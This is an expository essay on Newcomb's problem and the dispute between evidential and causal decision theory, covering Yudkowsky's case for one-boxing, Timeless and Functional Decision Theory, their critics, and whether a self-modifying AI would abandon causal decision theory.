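# Yudkowsky's case for one-boxing and Timeless Decision Theory

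## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. A player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a visible $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take only that box. Philosophers call taking only the closed box "one-boxing" and taking both "two-boxing". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, argued for one-boxing in January 2008 on the grounds that rational agents win. In 2010 he published Timeless Decision Theory (TDT), a decision rule that he hoped would justify one-boxing without giving bad advice in other problems.

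The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick calling the party "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick brought the problem to other philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) and returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*).

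Yudkowsky's first contribution was *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a blog post published on Overcoming Bias on 31 January 2008. He wrote that he had worked out a formal theory but would not present it, because he was a slow writer and the write-up was turning into a small book. He explained his motivations instead, and acknowledged that they did not decisively refute the opposing view. A summary of the theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, followed on 19 August 2009. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives the long account needed to judge whether the theory works. It was published by the Singularity Institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

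### The case for each choice

In the 2008 version, the predictor is a superintelligence called Omega from another galaxy. Omega sets two boxes in front of a human player and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if and only if Omega predicted that the player would take B alone. Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Everyone who took both boxes found B empty, and everyone who took only B found the million. The 2010 paper raises the record to a thousand games. By the time the player chooses, nothing can change what is in B.

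| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A two-boxer compares the two entries within each column. If B is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If B is empty, it pays $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, the player gains $1,000 by taking both. Yudkowsky illustrates this by supposing that box B has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see the contents but cannot signal. Whatever the friend sees, she knows that taking both would add $1,000.

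The argument for two-boxing relies on the dominance principle, which says that an act is preferable if it is better whether or not some fact holds, and the choice cannot causally affect that fact. Without the causal condition, a student could argue against revising for an exam because she will have had a nicer evening whether she passes or fails. Her argument fails because revising affects whether she passes. The argument for two-boxing does not seem to have this flaw, because the predictor has already left.

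The one-boxer argues from past results. In the 100 games so far, everyone who took only box B got $1,000,000 and everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, so a player who is about to take both should expect to get $1,000. Nobody has left with $1,001,000 or with nothing, so on this view the two-boxer has compared outcomes that almost never occur.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Nozick first presented the problem as a clash between dominance and maximising expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He then distinguished facts that are causally independent of an act from facts that are only probabilistically independent of it. According to Yudkowsky, later writers mostly adopted that distinction, and the debate shifted to two ways of calculating expected utility.

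Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news. For each possible state of the world *s*, the agent takes the probability of *s* on the supposition that she does act *a*, and weights the payoff by it:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects. Where the act has no influence on the state, as with the contents of box B, the agent uses the plain probability of the state and keeps it the same for every act:

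U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

The formulas differ only in the term P. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the causal theorist's probability as the one the agent has before updating on her own decision. An evidential theorist updates on that decision. A fuller statement of CDT replaces P(s) with the probability that *s* would hold if the agent did *a*, which equals P(s) when the act cannot influence *s*.

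Suppose now that the predictor is right 90% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and that utility is simply money. Under EDT the sums are:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

The evidential theorist takes one box. Under CDT, let *p* be the probability that box B is full:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

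Two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so the causal theorist does not need to know how accurate the predictor is. If the predictor is 90% accurate and he is sure that he will take both boxes, he should think B has a 10% chance of being full. He then values two-boxing at $101,000, as the evidential theorist does. They disagree only about the value of one-boxing, which he is sure he won't do. He values it at $100,000, since leaving box A behind would not make B any more likely to be full, while she values it at $900,000, since someone who leaves box A behind very probably has a full box B.

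The evidential argument also works with a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If *r* is the predictor's accuracy, the expected value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 × r, and that of two-boxing is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. The two are equal when r = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005, so one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever accuracy is above 50.05%. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If box B could hold only $2,000 instead of the million, the threshold would be 75%. Omega's 100 correct predictions in a row would have a probability of less than 1 in 10^30 if its accuracy were only 50.05%.

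### What philosophers choose

In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky called two-boxing "the dominant consensus in modern decision theory", which is a fair description of specialists' views but not of those of philosophers in general.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, has surveyed professional philosophers twice. In November 2009, it asked 931 faculty members about Newcomb's problem. According to its *Preliminary Survey results*, 292 (31.4%) favored taking two boxes and 198 (21.3%) favored taking one. The remaining 441 (47.4%) fell under "other", which included people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

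The 2020 survey, the most recent that PhilPapers lists, reached a wider population than the 2009 survey. *Survey Results* put two-boxing at 39.0% and one-boxing at 31.2% among 1,071 respondents, excluding another 714 who skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. These percentages look higher than those of 2009 mainly because they are calculated from a different base. If we compare only similar departments and count skipped answers, as in 2009, 31.2% chose two boxes in 2020 and 20.1% chose one, so opinion had barely changed.

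Decision theorists answer differently. An analysis of the later data, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, counts 48 of them, of whom 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. The sample is small, but the gap is wide, and specialists leaned the same way in 2009. A discussion of the earlier survey, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, adds that philosophy undergraduates split almost evenly, with 40 out of 217 favouring one box and 35 favouring two. Perhaps studying the arguments turns people into two-boxers, or perhaps two-boxers are more likely to stay in the field, but the surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

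### The chewing-gum case

EDT recommends one-boxing, but it appears to give plainly bad advice in a family of cases that philosophers call Solomon's problem. The name comes from a version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. A more common version imagines a gene that causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky made up a case about chewing gum instead, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers find that hard to set aside.

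A first study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. That looks like a good reason to avoid gum. A second study then finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks down the deaths by gene:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

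In both rows the chewers do better. Gum kills the bacteria that form the abscesses, and the gene produces both the disease and the taste for gum. (The invented figures do not quite fit together, since no mixture of 89% and 8% can average 90%, but nothing in the argument turns on that.)

A causal theorist chews the gum because, whatever probability he gives to having the gene, chewing lowers his risk of death by between 3 and 10 percentage points. An evidential theorist treats her choice as evidence about whether she has the gene. Suppose that 90% of chewers carry the gene and 10% of non-chewers do. Her chance of dying is then 80.9% given that she chews and 19.8% given that she doesn't, so by the EDT formula she should not chew. But she already has the gene or lacks it, and her choice can't change that. By abstaining she gives up real protection to avoid bad news, and most people who consider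 the case think this is a mistake.

Some defenders of EDT deny that she would make it. If the gene works by giving people an urge to chew, then an agent who has noticed her urge already has evidence that she carries the gene, and chewing adds no more. This reply, known as the tickle defence, is of little help to a one-boxer because, as Yudkowsky points out, its proponents believe that the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

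So EDT recommends taking one box and not chewing the gum, while CDT recommends taking both boxes and chewing the gum. In 1969, Nozick favoured taking both boxes, though he was not confident that he would convince anyone. He asked one-boxers to explain why dominance should govern the gene cases but not Newcomb's problem. Most two-boxers have answered that there is no relevant difference, and Gibbard and Harper wrote that the two have the same structure. Yudkowsky thought there was a difference, and he looked for a single rule that recommends both taking one box and chewing the gum.

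Nozick had already proposed, in 1993, that people weigh evidential and causal utility together. In Newcomb's problem, evidential utility favours one box by hundreds of thousands of dollars and causal utility favours two boxes by only $1,000, so almost any mixture favours one box. In the gum case, causal utility may still outweigh evidential utility. Yudkowsky responds with another invented case, Newcomb's Soda. Each subject in a clinical trial drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In past trials, 90% of the people who picked each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

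The calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Under EDT, chocolate is worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000; under CDT, vanilla is worth $1,000 more than chocolate. Any fixed weighting of the two theories that recommends taking one box must therefore also recommend chocolate. But the soda has already been drunk, and vanilla seems the obvious choice to many people. Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also chose vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. He conceded that the sample was small. Their answers suggest that people who take one box need not be reasoning by EDT or a blend of EDT and CDT, though they do not show that taking one box and choosing vanilla is rational.

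## Winning as the test of a rational choice

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* concerns how well the players do. He did not number his premises, but there are four:

1. Rational agents win, in the sense that they get as much as they can of whatever they value.
2. People who take one box predictably leave with more money than people who take both.
3. The predictor rewards the choice itself, whatever reasoning led to it.
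4. A rational person never envies someone else's choice when she could simply make that choice herself.

He concluded that a rational player takes one box. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers leave richer, but they deny that this reflects badly on two-boxing.

### What the slogan means

Yudkowsky's original wording was "Rational agents should WIN", followed by "Don't lose reasonably, WIN." Winning need not be selfish, since a person who values other people's happiness wins by bringing it about. He also proposed to look first at who gets rich and work out from that what is reasonable, which reverses the usual order of defining the reasonable decision and then asking whether reasonable people get rich.

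The slogan spread as "Rationalists should win", and some readers took it to mean that anyone who called himself a rationalist would get what he wanted without effort. In *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop using it. He had meant that if supposedly irrational people outdo you "on a systematic and predictable basis", you should reconsider what you think is rational. So losing one sensible bet doesn't show that you were irrational. In a more cautious version from December 2023, quoted in a reader's comment under the post, Yudkowsky describes how much you are winning as a "sanity check" on how rational you can claim to have been.

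Two-boxers lose systematically and predictably, so the clarified slogan still applies to them. But it works best against someone who thinks two-boxing is reasonable and just happens to lose. Yudkowsky recognised that many causal theorists instead think two-boxers win as much as anyone in their position could.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Causal theorists had long faced the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, replied that if someone good at predicting behaviour pays people for irrationality, irrational people will get rich. The philosopher David Lewis, another two-boxer, agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He added that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't in the box when they chose.

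Yudkowsky responded that he could imagine a being who rewards people who have a particular gene, whatever they choose. He could also imagine one who rewards people for choosing an option because it comes last alphabetically, and pays nothing to those who choose it for another reason. Losing to either being would not make someone a bad decision-maker. But Omega pays everyone it expects to take only box B, however they reach that decision.

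In 2010, Yudkowsky added the case of a predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q, leaves box B empty for them and fills it for everyone else. In this case everybody takes both boxes, because leaving box A behind gains them nothing, and the Q-theorists are unlucky. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a causal theorist who took one box would do as well as any other one-boxer.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the predictor is prejudiced against a way of thinking, but Gibbard and Harper's position does not depend on that complaint. They can agree that the predictor looks only at the choice and still hold that the choice it rewards is irrational.

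Lewis doubted that one-boxers had to accept his reply. He imagined a predictor who instead announces a million for whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standards. The announcement would make that choice the best news a player could have, so EDT would recommend it. The choice would then be both rational and irrational by EDT, which is impossible. An evidential theorist therefore never has to choose while expecting only the irrational option to make her rich. She can consistently keep treating riches as a sign of rationality, and Lewis called the dispute "a standoff".

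### Action-determined and decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper tries to define which problems are fair tests of a decision theory. A problem is *decision-determined* if its outcomes depend on nothing about the agent except what she chooses, or would choose, in the decisions she faces. It is *action-determined* if they depend on nothing about her except what she has already done. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but some decision-determined problems are not action-determined.

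Newcomb's problem depends on the player's choice twice. At 7 a.m., say, the predictor fills box B if she is the sort of person who will take one box, and at 8 a.m. she takes one box or two. The 7 a.m. step means that the problem is not action-determined, since she has not yet acted. It is decision-determined, and remains so if the predictor is right only 90% of the time. (Nozick's 1969 version is not. In a footnote, he had the predictor leave box B empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin, so it mattered how the player decided. Yudkowsky drops this condition.)

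The definition also prevents the winning test from being misapplied to chewing gum. People who avoid gum live longer on average only because fewer of them carry the gene. Since the outcome depends on the gene as well as the choice, the problem is not decision-determined, and their longer lives are not a reason to avoid gum. This is one answer to Nozick's question of why dominance should apply to the gene cases but not to Newcomb's problem.

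No agent can outperform a causal theorist on action-determined problems. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria, who works out how well each type of chooser does and then chooses as the most successful type would. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box. If she fully understands how a decision-determined problem works, no other agent can systematically outperform her on it.

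### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, gave a fuller reply to the taunt in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his version of the problem, a psychologist has paid $1,000,000 into the account of anyone he expects to refuse an extra $1,000. Rachel took the $1,000 and isn't rich like Irene, who refused it. Rachel explains that she knew she was the type who takes the money, and that the psychologist knew it too, so $1,000 was the most she could get.

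Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse the $1,000. Rachel admits it, since being that type would have made her a millionaire. But she envies only Irene's options. Irene could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel could choose between nothing and $1,000. Given Irene's options, Rachel would have taken the extra $1,000, so she can envy Irene and still think that Irene chose badly.

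Yudkowsky quotes this passage and rejects it. He defines rationality partly by the condition that "you never end up envying someone else's mere choices." The psychologist rewards everyone he expects to refuse the $1,000, so the only thing of Irene's that Rachel needs is her choice. Rachel might reasonably envy Irene's genes if he rewarded genes instead. Yudkowsky advises, "Just do the act you envy." He also points out that a two-boxer is in the strange position of hoping to find a convincing argument for one-boxing, because if she were going to find one, box B would probably be full.

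Yudkowsky and Joyce agree about which players get which payoffs and why, but they disagree about whether a player chooses her type when she chooses her act. Yudkowsky thinks that being the type who takes one box just means being someone who will take one box, which is up to the player. Joyce treats Rachel's type as already part of her situation when she deliberates, much like her genes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that causal agents have to see it this way and that Joyce's account of Rachel is consistent with this view.

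The distinction between the two classes of problem therefore does not refute Joyce. A causal theorist can say that only action-determined problems are fair, because they are the only ones in which everything that depends on the agent's choice comes after it. Anyone who calls Newcomb's problem fair because it is decision-determined assumes that the agent is responsible for her type as well as her act, which is the point at issue. Yudkowsky also argued that people in real life constantly guess what others will do and treat them accordingly, as in Derek Parfit's case of a stranded hitchhiker. This is a good reason to care about such problems, but it does not settle whether Rachel chose wrongly. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not shown CDT to be "irrational", only that its followers would sometimes wish they were more like Gloria.

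### Realistic predictors

The argument from riches gets much of its appeal from Omega's perfect record. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends two-boxing by describing predictors that could exist today. They would use ordinary statistical patterns in human behaviour and be right often enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal hopes that anyone who pictures such a predictor in detail will agree that taking both boxes is right.

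The argument from riches still applies to these predictors, though it feels weaker. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, one-boxers leave with $600,000 on average and two-boxers with $401,000. But 40% of two-boxers now leave with $1,001,000, more than any one-boxer gets, and 40% of one-boxers leave with nothing. This makes it harder to believe that the one-boxers understood something the two-boxers missed.

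Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, the simulated player is conscious too, and a player cannot tell whether she is the real one or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. CDT therefore recommends taking only one box, provided that she cares about what the real player receives. If accurate prediction does require simulation, and this view of consciousness is correct, then the cases in which one-boxing seems most obviously correct are no objection to CDT.

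### A million dollars in plain view

Gibbard and Harper had a second reply, which they thought refuted the argument from riches. Suppose the player opens the closed box and sees what is in it before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of the million people who have played, 10,000 found a million dollars, and only 100 of those also took the $1,000. The other 9,900 left it, explaining that they would not be millionaires if they were the sort of people who took it.

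CDT and EDT both recommend taking the $1,000. A player who can already see the million learns nothing more about it by leaving the $1,000. Yet almost everyone who gets rich leaves the $1,000. If getting rich is a sign of rationality, then it is rational to turn down a free $1,000 even after seeing the million. Gibbard and Harper found this absurd and concluded that the argument must be wrong in the original problem too.

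This is a serious problem for evidential theorists, who want to take the $1,000 and still criticize two-boxers for ending up poor. Yudkowsky avoids it by accepting the conclusion that Gibbard and Harper call absurd. Anyone who could bind herself before the predictor examined her would bind herself to leave the $1,000, and he thinks a rational person should act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. He also distrusts the feeling of absurdity, which he thinks comes from judging a new theory by the old one. If a new theory had to agree with the old one about every choice, nobody could ever change theories.

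He illustrates this with Abby, who has a brain fault that makes her pick the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four. Any other choice feels absurd to her. She therefore prefers an "eight percent chance of winning $100" to a "ninety percent chance of winning $10,000". She can still discover the fault by noticing that people who choose differently do better, or that her rule conflicts with other principles she accepts, for example that an extra option should never leave her worse off.

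Abby's case shows that a choice can feel absurd and still be right. But she does worse than other people who face the same four options. Among players who see a full box, those who also take the $1,000 leave with more than those who refuse it. The refusers come out ahead only if we also count the players who found the box empty.

### How to measure success

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about Functional Decision Theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017 as a successor to TDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he objects that whether FDT's followers do better depends on how we measure success. If we compare people who face the same choice, causal theorists do better in the transparent version, whether the box is full or empty. FDT's followers do better only if we also count how their dispositions affect which choices they face.

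Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should count those effects, but he does not think they determine what a person should do now. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret, and the victim knows nothing like this will happen to her again. People who never pay are less likely to be blackmailed, but she is already being blackmailed, and Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. He adds that the engineer could get much the same benefit by building a causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in.

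Schwarz also describes a case in which followers of FDT do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal theorist would. The case shows that followers of a one-boxing theory need not win everywhere. It is not a counterexample to what Yudkowsky claimed for Gloria, because the outcome depends on the father's decision as well as the son's.

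Schwarz knows of no neutral definition of a "fair" problem on which FDT always comes out ahead. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however they arose. But he admitted to a reader that he could not prove this test was better.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on both sides claim victory without defining good performance. He proposes imagining a population in which everyone has to follow a given theory, perhaps because of education or policy, and measuring how well they do. In Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on when people adopt the theory. If they adopt it before the predictor examines them, a population of one-boxers gets the millions. If they adopt it after the predictor has filled the boxes, two-boxers each get $1,000 more than one-boxers would. So even with a precise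 measure of winning, Yudkowsky and Joyce still disagree about which moment matters.

### A loss that the buyer could avoid

Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a case in which a causal theorist cannot excuse his losses by saying the money was never available. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

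Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average. Since it costs $1, he should expect to lose $0.25, when he could walk away and lose nothing.

A causal theorist buys a box anyway. He cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he uses the probabilities he had before choosing. Let *p₀*, *p₁* and *p₂* be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. These add up to 1.

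- Probability that the first box contains money: p₀ + p₂
- Probability that the second box contains money: p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 50% or more. By his calculation, the corresponding box is worth at least $1.50, and buying it brings an expected profit of at least $0.50. He also knows that once he has bought it, he will think it is probably empty.

Lewis's reply does not work here, because anyone can keep his money by walking away, so the seller has not reserved the good outcome for another type of person. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, every theory does badly in some problem that rewards people for following a different theory, but such problems do not generally make people lose money they could have kept. Their case therefore avoids the most natural charge of unfairness. The seller acts on a prediction, so the case is still not action-determined,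 and a causal theorist could dismiss it for that reason. But he would then have to dismiss Newcomb's problem as well, which is supposed to be a case where CDT gets the right answer and its rivals do not.

He might object instead that the loss is only an expected one, and that the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. His $0.20 loss is certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

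The seller could profit even if the buyer were hard to predict. If she were right only 51% of the time, she could do so by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and about $2.04. People are often more predictable than that, even when this puts them at a disadvantage. One online program had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The buyer could toss a coin to decide, but if the seller saw him do it, she could empty the boxes.

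A causal theorist could also accept the loss. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, had argued about earlier cases that a person can rationally choose something she knows she will regret, as long as she maximises causal expected utility given all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. This position is consistent, but it means defending a purchase that the buyer expects to consider a bad deal as soon as he has made it.

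Oesterheld and Conitzer call their first case "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. The case is weaker as an argument for one-boxing, because a buyer who follows a modified causal theory can avoid the loss and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He could consider several sets of probabilities rather than one, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Either box might well be empty, so he would buy neither. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under every set of probabilities, so he would take both.

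## Whether a self-modifying AI would keep causal decision theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays $0.20 on Monday to stop himself from making a purchase on Tuesday that he will then think is a good idea. A causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem also has a reason to restrict his later choice. If, before the predictor examines him, he binds himself to take only box B, he causes the predictor to put the million in it, so CDT recommends binding himself. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* concludes that an AI able to rewrite its own program would not remain a two-boxer.

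### From precommitment to self-modification

Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later choice. In 2010, Yudkowsky imagined that people had evolved the ability to make resolutions they would automatically carry out, perhaps to help them stick to diets. Suppose a causal theorist with this ability will meet a reliable predictor tomorrow. If he resolves today to take only box B, he will get $1,000,000. If he doesn't, he will take both boxes and get $1,000. The resolution is therefore worth $999,000 to him today, even though tomorrow he may wish he could take the extra $1,000 as well.

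The same ability does not help him in the chewing-gum case, because resolving to avoid gum would not remove the gene. Gibbard and Harper had written that the two problems have the same structure, but the problems differ in this respect even by CDT's own standards.

Evidential theorists also sometimes want to bind themselves to a choice in advance. In Newcomb's Soda, the trial gives each soda to half of the subjects at random. Before she drinks, an evidential theorist learns nothing about her soda by resolving to eat a particular flavour, so resolving to eat vanilla is worth $501,000 and resolving to eat chocolate is worth $500,000. If she waits until after drinking the soda to decide, she will choose chocolate.

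An AI that can edit its source code could bind itself to a future choice more easily than a person can. Suppose it follows causal decision theory (CDT), choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. It could add an exception to take only box B in Newcomb's problem. If it makes this change before the predictor examines it, the change causes box B to be full, so CDT ranks making the change above leaving the program alone. This argument doesn't depend on one-boxing being rational, because the AI follows CDT until it rewrites itself.

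The argument in the 2010 paper depends on four conditions:

- The agent can change its own decision rule.
- It thinks there is a significant chance that it will face Newcomb's problem.
- It considers the problem in advance, and not for the first time when box B is already full or empty.
- It places no value on following CDT for its own sake.

The chance can be small. If the change costs the equivalent of $1 and would gain $999,000, a probability of just over one in a million is enough.

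The last condition excludes agents who are too proud to change. According to Yudkowsky, Isaac Asimov once said that he would take only box A. An agent who valued clear thinking above any amount of money might likewise refuse to become a one-boxer. Such an agent would be content with CDT only because it had decided in advance that nothing could outweigh keeping it.

In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky says that the AI will rewrite itself to take one box. In the 2010 paper, he claims only that the AI would prefer the altered rule to its present one, since it might prefer a third rule to both.

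### Reflective consistency

Yudkowsky calls a decision rule *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who follows it wishes she had a different rule, even if she can't change it. A human two-boxer who thinks about Newcomb's problem beforehand and regrets that she isn't a one-boxer is reflectively inconsistent too. Yudkowsky knew of no general method for calculating how much a decision rule is worth, so he could only show the inconsistency for particular problems.

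A causal theorist may reply that wanting to bind oneself is not inconsistent. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted, but the causal theorist's preferences never change. He prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 before and after the prediction, and he binds himself only to influence the predictor.

Yudkowsky answers that people who decide on the spot to take one box get the same million as people who resolved to do so the day before, so a better decision rule would save them the trouble of binding themselves in advance. The causal theorist will object that an early resolution causes the million to be there and a late decision does not. The two sides therefore still disagree about whether causes or outcomes matter, but they can agree that a causal theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem would prefer to have a different rule.

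An agent's willingness to replace its decision rule does not show that the rule is irrational. Yudkowsky demonstrates this with a case he calls the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers a parent a choice between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she picks the box that comes first in the alphabet, and picks it for that reason. Taking box A to save the child doesn't count, and the superintelligence would know because it can read her thoughts. A human parent might be unable to comply. A self-modifying AI could give itself a rule to choose alphabetically for that hour, and any sensible AI that cared about the child would do so.

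In the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence rewards agents for deciding alphabetically, so a self-modifying AI would want to replace causal decision theory. That does not make choosing alphabetically more rational than considering consequences. Yudkowsky therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a rule only when the problem is fair, or "decision-determined", meaning that the payoff depends on what the agent chooses and not on how it reasons. Newcomb's problem meets this standard because the predictor rewards a choice. Joyce's reply allows a causal theorist to reject the standard and put Newcomb's problem in the same category as the Alphabetical Box.

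### What the causal agent would turn into

Gloria, the agent who always chooses as the most successful type of chooser would, never needs to bind herself. If she meets Newcomb's problem without warning, she can take one box, and a predictor who knows her will already have filled it. Yudkowsky compares her with Reena, an agent who follows causal decision theory but can make unbreakable resolutions. If Reena knows that a decision-determined problem is coming but not which one, she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. If she might face such problems at any time, she can resolve to copy Gloria in all of them. Yudkowsky concludes that Reena "transforms herself wholly into Gloria".

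This conclusion goes too far. Suppose a perfect predictor scans an agent at 7 a.m. and immediately fills box B or leaves it empty, and the agent chooses at 9 a.m.

| When the agent rewrites itself to take one box | Effect on box B | Value of the rewrite according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | The predictor sees the new rule and fills the box | Gain of $999,000 |
| 8 a.m. | None | Loss of $1,000 |

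A rewrite at 8 a.m. can't affect what is in box B. It only makes the agent leave box A behind. So an agent considering the rewrite at 6 a.m. has no causal reason to become a one-boxer in general. It should take one box when the predictor examines it after the rewrite, and both boxes when the predictor examined it before.

The same applies to Reena. Suppose another predictor scanned her yesterday and will offer her its boxes tonight. If she resolves this morning to copy Gloria in every problem, she will leave $1,000 behind tonight and, by her own reckoning, gain nothing. She would rather make an exception for predictions made before her resolution. But yesterday's predictor foresaw this exception and left out the million. She gets $1,000, while Gloria, in the same position, gets the million.

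Yudkowsky's reasoning works for predictions that nobody has made yet, and he does describe Reena as looking ahead before the predictor moves. But the resolution he gives her covers any such problem she ever meets, including those where the prediction was made before she resolved to one-box. Her successor would one-box only on predictions made after the rewrite that created it, and it would not later extend one-boxing to older predictions, because any further rewrite would also come too late to affect them.

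The start date matters for software that can be copied. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014), Nate Soares describes a trade between a player and an exact copy. Each holds a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other, and each must decide separately whether to give it away. Whatever the other does, keeping the token pays $100 more. Two causal agents therefore keep their tokens and get $100 each, although trading would have got them $200 each.

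If a causal agent expects someone to copy it at 7 a.m., it can rewrite itself at 6 a.m. to trade with its copies. The copy will inherit the new rule, so the rewrite causes both of them to trade. If the agent waits until 8 a.m., neither it nor its copy can change the other's rule, so each calculates that rewriting itself would cost $100, and both keep their tokens.

### Rational irrationality

A causal theorist can accept that the AI should rewrite itself and still say that two-boxing is rational. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He imagines an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber sees that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though it makes the man act irrationally.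 On this view, the AI is right to turn itself into a one-boxer but still acts irrationally each time it leaves the $1,000 behind.

David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. By that principle, the rewritten AI chooses rationally when it takes one box. But the principle also seems to imply that it is rational for an AI facing the Alphabetical Box to pick box A merely because A comes first.

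Yudkowsky's position falls between these two. He treats the Alphabetical Box much as Parfit would, as a case in which a good reasoner has cause to become a worse one, but he treats Newcomb's problem more as Gauthier would. He distinguishes the cases by whether the problem is fair, so the self-modification argument cannot settle the dispute about fairness. Still, an agent that follows CDT has a reason to stop following it, even if one-boxing is a mistake in the moment.

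### Parfit's hitchhiker

That reason would matter little if nobody ever faced anything like Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky's best example of a realistic case also comes from Parfit. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. The traveller promises to reward him once she is home. But she never does what will be worse for her, and once she is home, paying him will be worse for her. She also cannot lie convincingly, so the driver sees that she will not pay and leaves her there.

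In Yudkowsky's version, the reward is $100 and the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol. The driver is selfish and wants to know whether he will make $80 or lose $20; he has no wish to reward irrational people. His motive answers the complaint that only an eccentric superintelligence would care what someone is going to choose.

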